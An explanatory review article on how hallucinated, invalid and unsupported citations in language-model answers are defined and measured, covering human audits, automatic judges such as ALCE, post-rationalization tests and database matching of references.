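# Hallucinated and invalid citations in language-model answers: how they are measured and how citation instructions change the rate

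## What counts as a bad citation, and what a rate measures

Chatbots built on large language models, which generate text from patterns learned in a very large body of writing, often cite sources in their answers. Some of these sources do not exist, and others are real but do not support the statement they accompany. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a court sanctioned a New York lawyer for a brief with case citations that ChatGPT had made up. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) lists this case among several such incidents. Researchers have since measured both failures many times, but their figures are hard to compare, partly because they count different things under the same names.

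### One answer with four citations

Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether naps help people who work at night. The invented answer below makes four claims, each with one citation. A *claim* here means one checkable factual statement taken from an answer.

| Claim | Source cited | Does the work exist? | Are its details right? | Does it support the claim? | Is the claim true? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
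| A short nap speeds up reactions on a night shift | A trial with nurses | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Naps reduce accidents on the drive home | A paper that nobody wrote | No | – | No | Yes |
| Naps work best at around 3 a.m. | A laboratory study, with the wrong year and journal | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Naps of over an hour raise blood pressure | A study that never measured blood pressure | Yes | Yes | No | No |

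The reaction-time citation is sound. The accident citation is a *fabricated citation*, meaning one that points to a work or web page that never existed. The 3 a.m. citation describes a real study but gives the wrong year and journal, so a reader may not find it. The accident and 3 a.m. citations are both *invalid citations*, a wider term for any citation that does not lead to the work it describes, whether because the work is fabricated, the details are wrong or the link is dead. The blood-pressure citation is an *unsupported citation* because it leads to the right study, but the study does not back the claim.

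A dead link may point to a page that has disappeared or one that never existed. Rao and colleagues look up each dead address in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages. They classify an address as stale if it has an archived copy and as hallucinated if it doesn't. The archive is incomplete, so this method can classify some pages that did exist as hallucinated.

*How Are Citations Wrong?* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) sorts unsupported citations into nine categories and treats invented references as a separate problem. Some categories are simple slips, such as a changed number. Others take more reading to catch, as when a writer stretches a finding about Twitter to all social media or cites a source that supports only half of the sentence.

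The label *hallucinated citation* has no settled meaning. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), an audit of computing-education papers, reserves it for references that contain verifiably fabricated details and that repeated manual searches cannot match to a publication. The nap answer has one hallucinated citation under that rule. *CiteAudit* (2026) also counts a wrong year, venue or identifier, which makes two. Liu, Jin and colleagues (2026) note in *Do AI chatbots find what experts would?* that the word covers wrong details, untraceable references and misreported content, which makes three. An early study, *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?* (2023), used "hallucinate" and "fabricate" interchangeably, and some of the confusion may date from then.

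### Why a model writes references to nothing

A model works *closed-book* when it answers from what it learned in training, without search or supplied documents. It has no list of real publications to consult, and it generates a reference like any other text, a fragment at a time. References follow rigid templates, and *GhostCite* (2026) points out that models can easily reproduce the format whether or not the cited work exists.

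In an example from Niimi (2025), *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models*, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 was asked for recent papers on a marketing technique called RFM analysis. It returned four authors, a title, a journal, a volume and page numbers for a paper that does not exist. Some of the surnames belong to real researchers, the opening words of the title come from a real paper, and the journal is real, but the rest of the title and the numbers are made up. *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?* (2026) reports the same kind of citation, including real venues paired with titles they never published and titles that nearly paraphrase real ones. Each field looks right when checked alone, even though no paper matches the combination.

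*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons why a model guesses instead of leaving a gap. First, some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model cannot infer the ones it has not learned. The paper's analysis predicts that if 20% of birthdays appear exactly once in the training text, a model will give false dates for at least 20% of birthdays after its first stage of training. Second, later training could teach the model to say "I don't know", but most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank, so guessing never scores worse than admitting ignorance.

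The first half of this argument may not apply to references. An earlier theoretical paper, *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), suggests that few article titles are one-off facts of this kind, and therefore that inventing them is not statistically inevitable. Imperfect recall seems the more likely cause, and Niimi's main experiment is consistent with that. Niimi asked GPT-4.1 for five papers on each of twenty computer-science topics and told it to leave any uncertain field blank. Of the 100 references, 15 were fully correct, 68 matched a real paper but had some details wrong, and 17 matched nothing. The more citations a paper had, the more accurately the model reproduced its bibliographic record, and beyond about 1,200 citations the copy was nearly verbatim. The model got titles and first authors right at much lower citation counts than venues, while publication years were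 unreliable at every count. References with wrong details and wholly fabricated ones may therefore result from the same failure, to different degrees.

In *search-backed* answering, the system runs web searches and passes the results to the model, which can then copy real titles and addresses. Citations to sources that don't exist become rarer, and misreported sources make up a larger share of the remaining errors. In *HALLUHARD*, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) told models to cite sources for factual claims, and judged the reference and its content separately. The figures below are for research questions, as shares of the claims checked.

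| Model | Reference failures, without → with search | Content failures, without → with search |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 (reasoning mode) | 28.1% → 6.4% | 73.8% → 51.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% → 7.0% | 83.9% → 29.5% |

Content failures outnumbered reference failures even without search, but the ratio was higher with search. For GPT-5.2, there were fewer than three content failures per reference failure without search and about eight with it. For Opus 4.5, the ratio rose from roughly two to four.

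*Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap in research reports that models wrote using web search. For every frontier model tested, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% of citations led to pages on the right topic, but only 39% to 77% of citations supported the specific claims they were attached to.

Search does not eliminate errors in citation details either. In *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) asked three search-enabled models for the full references to 931 named papers. The models ran a search for 97.4% of the requests, but they got only 65.0% of bibliographic fields right for papers from 2025 and 2026, compared with 92.7% for much-cited papers. A plausible explanation is that the models find the paper and then fill in its details from training, but the vendors' interfaces do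 not show where each detail came from.

### How one answer gets many scores

The nap answer's error rate depends on which faults count. If only fabricated citations count as failures, the rate is 1 in 4, or 25%. The *existence rate*, the share of citations that a checker can match to a real work, is then 75%. If all invalid citations count, the failure rate is 50%. It is also 50% if a citation fails only when it gives its claim no support, but a different pair fails. The accident and blood-pressure citations fail this test, and the 3 a.m. citation passes. Counting every kind of fault gives a failure rate of 75%.

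Published rates depend heavily on whether citations with wrong details count as bad. For Niimi's 100 references, the rate is 17% if only untraceable works count and 85% if wrong details count too. In July 2026, Liu, Jin and colleagues put medical questions to three search-backed chatbots and traced 7,676 citations to real studies. Of these, 232 had wrong details. Another 23 citations led to no real publication. The rate is about 0.3% if only those 23 count and 3.3% if wrong details count too. Neither rate covers whether the cited works supported the chatbots' claims, which the study did not check.

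The rate also depends on the denominator. The nap answer has four claims with one citation each, so the numbers of claims, cited claims and citations are the same. In real answers, these numbers usually differ. Suppose the chatbot adds two claims with no source and gives the reaction-time claim a second sound citation. The answer now has six claims, four of them cited, and five citations.

| What counts as a failure | Share of citations | Share of cited claims | Share of all claims | Share of answers |
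|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated source only | 1 of 5 (20%) | 1 of 4 (25%) | 1 of 6 (17%) | 1 of 1 (100%) |
| Fabricated source, wrong details or no support | 3 of 5 (60%) | 3 of 4 (75%) | 3 of 6 (50%) | 1 of 1 (100%) |

If a checker also counted uncited claims as failures, the 50% would rise to 83%, even though all of these numbers describe the same text.

Researchers often report a *claim-level rate*, the share of checked claims that are wrong or unsupported, or a *response-level rate*, the share of answers with at least one such claim. The response-level rate can be much higher, because an answer with many citations has many chances to include a bad one. In *Verified Misguidance*, Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026) found that 13.1% of the citations from a Claude Sonnet model misreported their source, and 62.9% of its responses contained at least one such citation. The model gave an average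 of 12.7 citations per response.

Scoring smaller units gives a lower failure rate. Of the bibliographic fields that Rao and Callison-Burch scored, 83.6% were correct and only 1.8% were fabricated, but just 50.9% of references had every field right. The failure rate in that experiment is therefore 1.8% if it counts fabricated fields, 16.4% if it counts all fields that weren't correct, and 49.1% if it counts references with at least one such field.

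These percentages don't measure *exposure*, the number of bad claims or citations per answer, which is three in the longer nap answer. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) gave ten models identical sets of prompts and counted references as hallucinated when it could not verify that they were real. The rate was 11.4% for GPT-5-mini and 56.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5, about five times as high. Haiku also wrote nearly twice as many references, so it produced almost ten times as many unverified ones, 3,885 compared with GPT-5-mini's 406.

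Studies often use two measures of support. *Citation recall* is the share of statements that their cited sources fully support, and *citation precision* is the share of citations that help support their statement. In the longer nap answer, recall is 2 of 6 and precision is 3 of 5, if the checker opens the right study despite the citation's wrong details. In large studies, the checker is usually a *judge*, a language model or other program used to decide whether a claim or citation passes.

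### Existence, support and truth

Whether a source exists, whether it supports the claim and whether the claim is true are separate questions. The accident claim in the nap answer is true although its source is fabricated. *Do LLM Attribution Metrics Transfer?* (2026) notes that an answer can be correct while its citations fail to support it. When Seo and colleagues asked ten models about vitamin A in fish oil, all ten reached the same conclusion. Anthropic's models cited the US National Institutes of Health and reported it faithfully, but Perplexity's and Google's models cited marketing blogs, and 80% to 100% of those citations misreported the page.

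A citation can also pass when the claim is false. If the answer cited a wellness blog asserting that long naps raise blood pressure, instead of the blood-pressure study, the citation would pass on existence and on support, but the claim would be as false as before. It is hard to say how common this is. In Seo and colleagues' data, 19.8% of citations failed only because the type of source was unsuitable for the subject, such as a personal blog for a medical question. The answers reported those sources faithfully enough to pass on support, but the study did not test whether the claims were true.

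Terminology adds to the confusion. Onweller and colleagues call their support score "factual accuracy", even though a true statement scores zero if the cited page does not contain it. In computer science, "grounded" commonly means that an answer sticks to the documents supplied, but *Hallucination-Free?* (2024), a study of legal research tools, used it for correct answers based on law that governs the question. An answer that accurately reports a case from the wrong jurisdiction is therefore grounded in the computer-science sense but "misgrounded" in the legal one.

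A citation can support a claim that the model did not take from the cited document. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) describes a model that already has the answer from training and then attaches a document that agrees with it. Checks that compare only the claim with its source cannot detect this.

The *citation instruction* is the part of a prompt that specifies whether, where, how often or in what form to cite sources. It matters to all of these measurements because it can change which claims and references the model writes. It also changes what a checker can examine, because an uncited claim can be true or false, but there is no source to check for whether it exists or supports the claim.

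## Judging whether a cited source supports a claim

A quick search can often show whether a source exists, but deciding whether it supports a claim takes judgment. If an answer says that a drug halves the risk of stroke and cites a trial in which the risk fell by 45%, one reader may accept the citation and another may not. Two papers from 2023 set rules for making this judgment, one for human readers and one for a program, and later studies build on them.

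### Human readers and four search engines

In *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023) audited four search engines that wrote answers with citations: Bing Chat, NeevaAI, perplexity.ai and YouChat. They collected the answers in February and March 2023, so the scores describe early products. Each engine got the same 1,450 queries, 700 of which were past Google searches. The other 750 were split equally among machine-written debate topics, how-to searches, old questions from a Reddit forum for simple explanations, new questions from that forum, and essay questions from the entrance exam for All Souls College, Oxford. They submitted the new Reddit questions as soon as users posted them, so that the engines could not copy the replies.

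Thirty-four crowd workers who had passed a qualification test scored the answers in four steps:

1. They read the answer without its citations and rated how fluent and how helpful it was.
2. They went through it sentence by sentence and removed any sentence that needed no source, such as "Would you like to learn more?" Every sentence about the outside world stayed in, however obvious.
3. They opened each cited page and marked whether it gave its sentence full, partial or no support. Full support meant that a reader could truthfully put "according to this page" in front of the sentence.
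4. Where a sentence had several citations, they decided whether the pages together supported all of it.

The study treats each sentence as one statement, even if it contains several claims. It calculates citation recall and citation precision from the workers' marks. Recall excludes sentences that needed no source. For precision, a citation that fully supports its statement always counts. A citation that partially supports its statement counts only if the cited pages together support the whole statement and no single page does so alone. For example, if a sentence says that cycling improves heart health and lowers cholesterol, and cites one page for each benefit, both citations count because the two pages support the whole sentence only when combined.

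| Engine, early 2023 | Citation recall | Citation precision | Helpfulness (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| perplexity.ai | 68.7% | 72.7% | 4.56 |
| NeevaAI | 67.6% | 72.0% | 4.48 |
| Bing Chat | 58.7% | 89.5% | 4.34 |
| YouChat | 11.1% | 63.6% | 4.62 |
| Average | 51.5% | 74.5% | 4.50 |

YouChat left most of its statements without a source, which lowered the average recall to 51.5%. The other three engines averaged 65.0%. The average also depends on the mix of questions. Recall across the engines was 63.4% for Google searches with a short factual answer and 44.3% for the Oxford essay questions, which few web pages answer directly.

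The engines with the most precise citations got the lowest ratings for helpfulness. The correlation was −0.96, though it rests on only four engines. Liu and colleagues suspect that copying from sources explains this pattern. Bing Chat stayed closest to the wording of its sources, so its citations usually supported its sentences, even when those sentences didn't answer the question. When asked whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society, for example, it copied passages about biological evolution.

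Three workers independently scored each of 250 answers, and any two of them agreed on whether a citation supported its claim 82% of the time. An automatic judge is unlikely to agree with people much more often than people agree with each other.

### A program in place of the readers

Human scoring is slow and expensive, and it must be repeated for every new model. *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (Gao, Yen and colleagues, 2023) introduced ALCE, a benchmark that automates the scoring, and used it to compare models and prompts. ALCE has 3,000 questions from three collections. The two relevant here are ASQA, a set of ambiguous factual questions, and ELI5, a set of "how" and "why" questions from Reddit. For each question, a system retrieves 100-word passages from Wikipedia or the web, and the model writes an answer that cites them. As in the human audit, each sentence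 normally counts as one statement.

The judge is an *entailment model*, a program trained to decide whether one text implies another. It receives all the passages cited for a statement, joined into one text, and outputs 1 if they imply the statement and 0 if they don't. Write *s* for the statement, *C* for its cited passages and φ(*C*, *s*) for the output. The two scores are then:

- **Recall of a statement** = 1 if *C* is not empty and φ(*C*, *s*) = 1. Otherwise it is 0.
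- **Precision of a citation** *c* = 1 if the statement's recall is 1 and *c* is not irrelevant. Otherwise it is 0.
- A citation *c* is **irrelevant** if φ(*c*, *s*) = 0 and φ(*C* without *c*, *s*) = 1. In words, it does not support the statement alone, and the other citations support the statement without it.

An answer's recall is the average over its statements, and its precision is the average over its citations. The invented answer below, about the Eiffel Tower, has four statements and five cited passages, A to E. In this example, the entailment model makes no mistakes.

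| Statement | What the cited passages contain | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Eiffel Tower opened in 1889 and is 330 metres tall. | A and B: only the year. C: only the height. | 1 | A: 0, B: 0, C: 1 |
| Gustave Eiffel's company built it for a world's fair. | D: all of this. | 1 | D: 1 |
| Workers repaint it by hand about every seven years. | E: the interval, but nothing about the method. | 0 | E: 0 |
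| Nearly seven million people visit it each year. | No citation. | 0 | – |

Recall is 2 of 4, or 50%, and precision is 2 of 5, or 40%. Passage A fails because it lacks the height, and B and C cover the whole statement without it. B fails because it also lacks the height, and A and C cover the whole statement without it. C passes because no other passage gives the height. E fails because its statement is not fully supported.

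In the original 2023 tests, ChatGPT scored 73.6% on recall and 72.5% on precision for ASQA. On the more open-ended ELI5 questions, it scored 51.1% and 50.0%.

### Where recall and precision mislead

Passages A and B both confirm the year, and a careful writer might well cite both. ALCE rejects each one because the remaining passages support the statement without it, although removing both would leave the year with no source. The human audit counts A, B and C because each gives partial support and together they support the whole statement. It also counts D, so precision is 4 of 5, or 80%. The same answer therefore scores 40% under ALCE and 80% under the audit, even if the program and the readers agree about what every passage contains.

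Two passages that each support the whole statement both pass ALCE's test, so the penalty can affect only citations that support part of a statement. Gao and colleagues acknowledge the problem and explain that no available model could recognise partial support. They tried prompting ChatGPT to do it, but the results were poor.

Partial support also complicates human scoring. Suppose the second Eiffel Tower statement also cited a passage that mentions the world's fair but not the builder. This citation would fail under the 2023 audit's rule because passage D already supports the whole statement. When Gao and colleagues asked people to check ALCE's scores, they used a more lenient rule, under which any partly supporting citation passes if the statement as a whole has full support, so the new citation would pass. Passage E confirms most of its sentence but would fail under both rules, as would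 a passage about a different tower.

Recall depends on where one statement ends and the next begins. The Eiffel Tower answer makes seven separate claims: the year, the height, the builder, the fair, the repainting interval, the hand painting and the visitor numbers. The passages support five of them, so counting claims instead of sentences raises recall from 50% to 71%. With sentences as the unit, joining the last two with "and" would leave three statements and a recall of 67%, with the same content. Liu and colleagues chose sentences because they found no clear definition of a claim. They also point out that a citation marker after two claims may belong to both or only to the second.

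A system can score almost perfectly on citation recall and precision by copying its source. Gao and colleagues tested one that only returned the first two sentences of the top search result and cited that result. On ASQA it scored 98.7% on both measures, but its answers contained only 18.9% of the expected facts, compared with 40.4% for ChatGPT. Citation scores are therefore of little use without a separate measure of answer quality.

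Qian, Fan and colleagues (2024), in *On the Capacity of Citation Generation by Large Language Models*, proposed new definitions for both measures:

- **Precision:** a citation is relevant if it supports the statement alone, or if it completes a group of the statement's other citations that would not support the statement without it.
- **Recall:** a statement drops out of the calculation if it has no citation and the passages supplied to the model, taken together, do not support it.

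The precision rule corrects the score in the Eiffel Tower example. Passages A and B each supply the support that C lacks, so precision becomes 80%, the same as under the human rules. A citation that only partly supports a claim still fails if another citation fully supports it.

The recall rule is harder to defend. It is meant to exclude common knowledge and linking sentences, such as an announcement of what comes next. But if none of the supplied passages mentions visitor numbers, it also excludes the Eiffel Tower answer's last statement, and recall rises from 50% to 67%. It would exclude a made-up visitor number in the same way, so a model isn't penalized for stating facts that have neither a citation nor any basis in the documents it was given.

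The choice of definition had large effects on scores. Changing it raised GPT-3.5's precision on ELI5 from 24.9% to 47.2% for the same answers, while recall rose only from 23.3% to 25.0%. On a third collection, WebGLM-QA, precision fell for all six models that Qian and colleagues had trained further on answers with citations, including Llama 3, which fell from 83.0% to 77.8%. The new rule as described cannot lower a score, because every citation that passes ALCE's test also passes the new one, so the program that computed the scores probably differs from the description.

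Qian and colleagues report results under both definitions, since some uses call for short lists of sources and others for thorough ones. It would help if more studies did the same. A precision score is hard to interpret unless the study explains how it treats partial support.

### How well judges agree with people

Gao and colleagues compared ALCE's judgments with those of paid human readers. If the readers' judgments are taken as correct, ALCE's entailment model judged 85.1% of statements and 77.6% of citations correctly. *Cohen's kappa*, which measures agreement beyond chance on a scale where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement, was 0.698 for the statement judgments (recall) and 0.525 for the citation judgments (precision).

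The average scores were much closer than these figures suggest. ALCE gave ChatGPT's ASQA answers a recall of 75.3%, and the readers gave them 74.7%, because ALCE's errors nearly cancelled out. For every 100 statements that ALCE marked as unsupported, the readers judged 16 to be supported, and ALCE missed roughly 18 other unsupported statements. A judge can therefore estimate an overall rate fairly well and still be unreliable about a particular citation. The errors were less balanced for precision. The readers disagreed with ALCE on about a third of the citations it marked as irrelevant, largely because it cannot detect partial support.

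The errors stop cancelling out when someone uses the judge to select answers. Gao and colleagues generated four answers to each question and kept the one with the highest automatic recall. On ASQA, ALCE's recall score rose by 8.6 points, but the readers' score rose by only 4.6, so nearly half of the apparent improvement came from picking answers that the judge scored too highly. On ELI5 the difference was smaller, with rises of 10.2 and 8.9 points. Training a model to score well with a judge carries the same risk, so a judge's scores are less trustworthy for a system that was developed using that judge.

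Newer studies often use a general language model as the judge. In *FACTUM*, Dassen, Kotula and colleagues (2026) used Llama 3.1 70B to decide whether cited documents supported the sentences in reports by two smaller Llama models. Two people then checked 100 randomly chosen verdicts. Measured by average kappa, the judge agreed with them almost as well (0.68) as they agreed with each other (0.71).

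This evidence is encouraging but limited. The judge found 200 of the 873 citations in the dataset unsupported, so the sample of 100 probably included only about 25 such cases, too few to tell whether the judge tends to miss a particular kind of error. The judge also answered only a narrow question about documents it was given, and agreement could be lower when a judge has to find the source first or read a long paper.

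A high kappa on one task does not show that a judge is reliable on another. *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias* (Khurana, Ramana RN and Kumar, 2026) studied how citations in a prompt affect a model's answers, and reported a kappa of 0.83 from a human check of 1,500 outputs. The judge was told whether each claim was true and only had to decide whether the model's output was a hallucination. It could not check whether a source supported a claim. Studies with other tasks, including *HALLUHARD*, need to compare their own judges with people.

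For questions with one known source document, *Cite Pretrain* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) checked whether the model cited that document, rather than judging whether the citation supported the answer. This check is easy to run and consistent, but the paper notes that it can count a valid citation as wrong if another document also supports the answer.

### Sources that support a claim but did not produce it

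Even a perfect check of support cannot show whether the model took a claim from the cited source or attached the source afterwards. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* calls a citation *post-rationalized* if it was attached afterwards, and *faithful* only if the source both supports the claim and influenced what the model wrote.

Whether a model took a fact from the cited source or recalled it from training and then added the citation may not matter to a reader who only wants to verify that fact. It matters more if the source is supposed to control the answer. Suppose a hospital updates a dosage guideline in the documents that its chatbot searches. If the chatbot takes the dose from the guideline, it should give the new dose. If it recalls the dose from training and adds the guideline as a citation, it may keep giving the old dose, which the cited guideline now contradicts.

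Some systems are designed to add citations after the answer is written. In one of the 2023 ALCE experiments, ChatGPT answered without seeing any passages, and a search program then attached the best-matching passage to each statement. On ASQA, the answers contained 38.3% of the expected facts, compared with 40.4% when the model saw the passages first, but citation recall fell from 73.6% to 26.7%. Gao and colleagues read the outputs and found that the text was often correct but did not resemble any retrieved passage closely enough to be matched to it.

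Post-rationalization is harder to detect when a model writes the answer and the citations together. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* reported the most widely quoted figure, "up to 57%", from an experiment in December 2024. Command R+, which Cohere had trained to answer from documents, answered Google search questions using five retrieved documents. The researchers took a short phrase, typically two to four word fragments long, from a cited part of the answer, added it to the end of another document, and asked the question again. A phrase such as "Emperor penguin" carries no information without context, so they reasoned that a model that really used its sources would have no reason to cite the altered document for it.

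When the phrase was added to a randomly chosen document, the model cited that document in 12% of cases. The rate was 57% for retrieved documents that looked relevant but were not cited in the first answer, and 55% for documents the first answer had cited for something else. These percentages count only the repeat answers in which the phrase appeared again, which made up 63% to 70% of all repeat answers. The 57% measures how one model responded to planted text, so it does not show how often that model post-rationalizes its citations in normal use.

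Khurana and colleagues repeat the figure without these details, as a finding about citations in retrieval systems generally. They attribute it to Dassen and colleagues, who cite the 2024 experiment but do not report the number, so the citation does not support the claim. Dassen and colleagues had deliberately included a false citation in their own paper. They cited Shakespeare's sonnets as evidence that citations increase readers' trust, and revealed this at the end to show how easily readers miss such a reference.

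Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test with Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller open model, and found lower rates. They took four consecutive words from a sentence the model had written and inserted them into a retrieved passage that the sentence had not cited. They then ran the model again and counted how often the same sentence cited the altered passage, whether or not the inserted words reappeared.

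| Question set | Sentences whose citation moved to the altered passage |
|---|---|
| Natural Questions (Google searches) | 14.0% |
| HAGRID (Wikipedia) | 14.8% |
| QAMPARI (Wikipedia) | 9.1% |
| RAGTruth (web text) | 2.9% |

In one case, the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker in a Batman film and cited an article about the actor. The researchers then added the words "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon, although the article about Ledger was still available.

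Both experiments used Natural Questions. Their rates are similar for random documents (12% and 10.8%) but differ widely for retrieved but uncited documents (57% and 14.0%). The experiments used different models, scoring rules and documents. Command R+ had classed the altered documents as relevant before it answered, which may have made it more likely to cite them.

The repeat study also ran the test without the planted words, a control that the original lacked. This exposed a problem with documents that the first answer had already cited for another sentence. The model cited those documents every time even without the planted words, because the researchers had selected them for having been cited. Counting any citation of the altered document therefore overstates the rate, at 79% to 90%. When Khan and Bhuyan counted only citations attached to the right sentence, the rate was 11% to 20%. The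 55% in the original experiment may be too high for the same reason, depending on how strictly it matched citations to phrases.

A moved citation does not necessarily prove post-rationalization. Khan and Bhuyan point out that the altered passage contains the planted words, so a model that cites it may be following the instruction to answer from the passages. They did not check by hand how often this explanation fits. A moved citation also does not prove that the first one was unfaithful. In the Ledger case, the model cited the right article until someone tampered with the alternatives. The test shows that matching words can influence which source a model cites, even when a better one is available. This is a weaker finding than their conclusion that about one citation in seven is unfaithful on Wikipedia-based questions.

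Khan and Bhuyan tested three search agents built on the same Qwen model and trained with rewards for correct final answers. None moved its citations significantly less often than the original model, and one moved them slightly more often on RAGTruth. The study was only large enough to detect a change of about seven percentage points, so the training may have produced a smaller improvement. The agents also had to work from fixed passages and could not run searches, which they had been trained to do.

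A more direct approach is to look at the model's internal activity as it writes a citation. Dassen and colleagues measured how strongly two Llama models drew on the supplied documents and on knowledge learned in training. Correct citations tended to come with more activity in the parts of the network associated with stored knowledge. This suggests that a model can both recall a fact and read it in a source, and may use one to confirm the other. The measurements are not yet a dependable test of support. For the larger model, the best detector caught about 69% of unsupported citations, but only a third of the citations it flagged were unsupported according to the judge.

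## Checking whether a cited work exists

In *Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT*, Walters and Wilder (2023) checked by hand whether cited works existed. In April 2023 they asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for short literature reviews on 42 topics, such as the original purpose of Stonehenge and the effects of Brexit on the British economy. They searched for each of the reviews' 636 references in Google Scholar, PubMed, library catalogues and publishers' websites. They counted a reference as real if its title and authors matched or nearly matched those of an actual work, so a real article cited with the wrong journal name was an error rather than a fabrication. Before calling an article fabricated, they also looked through the journal issue that should have contained it.

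GPT-3.5 fabricated 55% of its references and GPT-4 18%. Among the references to real works, 43% from GPT-3.5 and 24% from GPT-4 had wrong details, most often in the year or the volume, issue and page numbers. About 26% of GPT-3.5's references and 62% of GPT-4's were therefore both real and correct. GPT-4 did worst on book chapters, fabricating 70% of those it cited, compared with 18% of articles.

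These figures describe early products. Newer audits cover tens or hundreds of thousands of references, so a program has to search for them, and its designers have to decide how close a match must be.

### Scoring a reference against a database

*Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?*, by Zhao, Tang and Qian (March 2026), describes one such program in full. They put 144 questions to four closed-book models under five different prompts, and the program checked all 17,443 references in the answers. It works in four steps:

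1. **Parse.** The program splits each reference into title, authors, venue, year and DOI, a permanent identifier that publishers register for a work. A reference that it cannot split counts as unresolved.
2. **Look up.** If the reference has a DOI, the program looks it up in Crossref, a registry of publishers' records. It also searches by title in Crossref and in Semantic Scholar, an index of academic papers, and takes up to five results from each.
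3. **Score.** It compares each result with the reference and calculates a score between 0 and 1.
4. **Label.** A score of 0.85 or more means *existing*, and a score from 0.60 up to 0.85 means *unresolved*. A lower score, or no result at all, means *fabricated*.

The score is a weighted sum:

*s* = 0.60*t* + 0.20*a* + 0.15*y* + 0.05*v*

Here *t* is the similarity of the titles, *a* is the overlap between the authors' surnames, and *v* is the similarity of the venue names. The year score *y* is 1 if the years match, 0.5 if they differ by one, and 0 otherwise.

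Two citations from the invented answer about naps show how this works. Suppose the 3 a.m. citation, which describes a real study, has the right title and authors but gives the year as 2018 instead of 2015 and a journal name partly similar to the real one. Suppose also that the accident citation describes a paper that doesn't exist, and the closest record has a fairly similar title and different authors but happens to share its journal and year.

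| Part of the score | 3 a.m. study: similarity → points | Accident paper: similarity → points |
|---|---|---|
| Title (0.60) | 1.0 → 0.60 | 0.7 → 0.42 |
| Authors (0.20) | 1.0 → 0.20 | 0.0 → 0.00 |
| Year (0.15) | 0.0 → 0.00 | 1.0 → 0.15 |
| Venue (0.05) | 0.6 → 0.03 | 1.0 → 0.05 |
| **Total** | **0.83** | **0.62** |

Both references end up unresolved, although one work is real and the other is not. The 3 a.m. citation would have scored about 0.91 and passed as existing if its year had been wrong by only one. The accident citation would have scored about 0.55 and counted as fabricated if its year had differed by one from that of the closest record.

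### The unresolved references

To test the program, Zhao, Tang and Qian searched for 100 of the references themselves in Google Scholar and DBLP, a computer-science bibliography.

| Program's label | Existing, by hand | Unresolved, by hand | Fabricated, by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing (32) | 31 | 1 | 0 |
| Unresolved (35) | 4 | 15 | 16 |
| Fabricated (33) | 2 | 2 | 29 |

The program and the researchers agreed on 75 references, with a kappa of 0.63. The program was usually right when it labelled a reference as existing or fabricated. Of the 35 references it left unresolved, the researchers found that 16 were fabricated, confirmed four as real, and could not settle the other 15.

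This group made up between 36% and 61% of the references, depending on the model and the prompt, so how it is counted strongly affects the fabrication rate. The table below shows the rate calculated in four ways for the simplest prompt, which asked for one paragraph with exactly five citations.

| Treatment of unresolved references | Claude Sonnet | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
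| Count none as fabricated | 15.7% | 36.9% | 44.2% |
| Leave them out of the calculation | 29.2% | 84.4% | 83.1% |
| Count 16 in 35 as fabricated, as in the hand check | 36.8% | 62.6% | 65.6% |
| Count all as fabricated | 61.9% | 93.2% | 91.0% |

Claude Sonnet's rate could be 16% or 62% with the same references. Llama looks better than Qwen in the first row and slightly worse in the last, a difference small enough to be chance.

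The third row is the best estimate, but it is rough. It assumes that the share of fabricated references in the unresolved group is the same for every model, and it estimates that share from only 35 references. The true share could plausibly be between 30% and 62%, which would put Claude Sonnet's rate between about 30% and 44%. When Zhao, Tang and Qian made the same adjustment for every model and prompt, fabrication rates ranged from 33% to 75%, and the direction of their main comparisons did not change.

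### Moving the cut-off

For *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, M. Z. Naser asked ten models for papers on 101 topics in structural engineering, climate science, biomedicine and language technology. He asked for at least eight papers per topic and told the models to cite only those they were confident existed. A program searched three databases for each reference and scored the match out of 100, with 60 points for the title and 20 each for the authors and the year. The study had no separate category for doubtful matches, so every reference that scored below 80 counted as hallucinated. By this rule, 41.7% of all 69,557 references were hallucinated, with rates ranging from 11.4% to 56.8% across the models.

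Naser also tried a cut-off of 65, which reduced the overall rate to 17.4%. The rate for Llama 4 Maverick fell from 33.5% to 11.8%, and Kimi K2.5 dropped from sixth place to last.

The lower overall rate is probably a better estimate of fabrication. Naser had GPT-4.1-mini search the web for 225 of the references, 75 from each band of scores. The model classified as real 71 of the 75 references that scored 65 to 79, and 8 of the 75 that scored lower. If those shares hold for the whole dataset, about 60% of the references counted as hallucinated refer to real works, and the true fabrication rate is around 17%. Many of the references to real works may still have wrong details, so they could be invalid without being fabricated.

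Even 17% may be too low for a model that has to recall papers unaided. The study's two kinds of open request had failure rates of 74.1% and 55.0% with the cut-off at 80. Both are higher than the overall rate of 41.7%, so the overall rate must include other references. These may come from a third set of prompts, which gave the models a list of papers to choose from.

### Why the large audits disagree

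*GhostCite* covers far more references. It tested 13 models on 40 fields of computer science, using prompts that named a field and an example paper and asked for exactly 10, 20 or 30 references. Of the 331,809 references that could be extracted, 50.3% were invalid. The rate ranged from 14.2% for DeepSeek V3.1 to 94.9% for Tencent's Hunyuan.

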